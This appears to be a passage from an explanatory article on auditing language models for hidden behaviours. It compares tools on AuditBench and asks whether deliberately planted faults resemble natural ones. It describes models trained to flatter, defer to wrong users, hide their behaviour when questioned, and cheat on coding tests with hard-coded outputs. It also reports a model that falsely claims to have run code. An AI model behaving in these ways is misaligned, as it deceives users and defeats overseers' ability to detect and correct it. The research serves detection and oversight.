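The methods' results also vary by behaviour, which the averages don't show. The auditing program lowered the overall success rate, but it helped the agent notice models that defer to users who are wrong. The agent identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the program's results and in 17 with chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the program's results and in 60 with chat alone. An evaluator might therefore find more by using both methods than by choosing the one with the higher average.

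The success rates measure recall and ignore false alarms. Every model had a planted fault, and nine wrong guesses did not lower the agent's score if the tenth was right. An agent that always guessed "flatters the user" would be right about every model planted with flattery, without any evidence. Testing the agent on models with no planted fault as well, and counting the faults it reported in them, would show how much to trust its guesses.

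### Why a useful tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They ran each tool on fixed inputs and gave the results to a model, which made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. They also asked a judge that knew the behaviour whether individual results were strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

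One problem is that agents use tools too little or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the text-sampling tools, the agent never used it. When agents had a tool that could push the model towards unusual replies, they often chose inputs that led to replies the model would have given anyway. This happened much less when a second model wrote many varied inputs.

A tool can also distract the agent. One tool that alters internal values often made models admit to misconduct they had never been trained to commit, and the agent wasted effort investigating these false confessions. Agents that read the auditing program's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

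Finally, it is easier to recognise evidence when you know the answer than to work out the answer from the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A tool that reads the model's internal values found signs of programming contests and their input and output formats. A judge who knew the planted behaviour would see the connection, but the agent missed it and asked general questions about puzzles and code.

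People can have similar trouble with suggestions. Of the students who looked for failures in the shopping assistant, 24 said the AI's suggestions led them to attacks they might not have thought of, while 10 said their own messages were more creative or effective. One student said the suggestions helped them get started but were less useful once they had a clear idea.

Testing a tool on its own takes few resources and is useful during development, but the final comparison has to include whoever will use the tool. Evaluators may also need to repeat it when the user changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than today's best models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

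### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

Planted faults are useful for comparing methods only if a method that finds them can also find faults that arise by accident. AuditBench's results cast doubt on this because they depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For models trained on documents and then taught to imitate evasive replies, the average success rate across configurations was 51.3%, and the best tool reached 86.6%. For models trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, the average was 22.2%. On those models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If the benchmark had included only the first kind of model, its results would have strongly favoured tools that barely help with the second, and nobody knows which kind more closely resembles a model with a natural fault.

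In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They were trying to rule out the possibility that some models are easier to audit simply because they show the planted behaviour more often.

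How easily tools detected a quirk varied widely among the seven training methods, and a method that made one quirk easy to find often didn't do so for another. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences weren't just noise. One method mixed examples of the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how an accidental fault might arise. The resulting quirks were usually among the hardest to detect. Quirks were also hard to detect in models that learned them by imitating the output of a model that already had them. One tool that interprets a model's internal values identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators and 41.1% in models trained with the seven methods.

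If natural faults are more like the ones in these harder models, published success rates are too high. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and the tools all worked on the models' internal values. The best tools in AuditBench instead collected text from the model, so their success rates might not fall in the same way.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 existing models that researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. On average, these models kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. In one example, the model gave no explanation when asked for one. An auditor who can't get an explanation from a damaged model learns little about how hard it would be to question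 a working one.

Wang and colleagues propose three conditions for a realistic planted fault. The model should show the planted behaviour when it is supposed to, it should keep its knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation, and its writing and internal values should look like the original model's on ordinary requests. None of the 11 earlier projects they reviewed had fully reported how well models kept their ability to hold a conversation, although AuditBench includes checks of whether its models still follow instructions.

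Researchers planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of the models. The tools revealed more about racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models with better chat quality. Damage to a model's abilities can therefore make an audit harder or easier, so a comparison can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount. These are correlations, and something else about the training may explain them.

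Undoing part of the training can reduce the damage. In one model with an age bias, Wang and colleagues scaled the changes from training down to 80% of their size. The model still showed the bias about as often, and its medical accuracy and style of reasoning generally moved closer to the original model's.

A model may not show the fault that was planted in it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in an experiment. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the original model, with the 95% interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The six that failed included those meant to flatter users, promote themselves,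 favour Russia and defer to users' mistakes.

A model could fail this screen because it rarely showed the behaviour, or because the original model showed it almost as often. Either way, the benchmark's answer key is misleading. For example, an auditor may be right to report that such a model has no special tendency to flatter, but the benchmark will count the report as a miss.

The screen doesn't directly undermine AuditBench's main results, because Kane and colleagues used versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, while the 35.5% and 58.0% come from versions built on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama version showed its behaviour more often than the original model did, but this is a weaker requirement than Kane and colleagues' screen, which some Llama versions might also fail. The Llama versions trained to flatter and to self-promote probably did learn those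 behaviours, since the investigator reliably identified both through ordinary chat.

The most direct way to check a method is to try it on a natural fault that somebody has already found another way. Kane and colleagues did this with a method that retrains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster. The method separated all seven of the screened AuditBench models from the original. They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Another team had discovered this behaviour through a very large search, after ordinary test prompts had failed to reveal it. Retraining 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much of the behaviour as retraining all of them. For two behaviours that the large search had looked for and not found, that figure was zero.

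This is some evidence that a method tested on planted faults can work on natural ones. But Kane and colleagues tested the method on very few natural behaviours and did not measure how often it raises false alarms. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor has to suspect a fault before looking for it.

Developers can also test methods on past faults in their own systems, as Anthropic did when it gave its automatic code reviewer the change that had made Claude Code forgetful. These faults are realistic, but they are all ones that somebody eventually noticed. A method could find every one of them and still miss the kinds that nobody has noticed.
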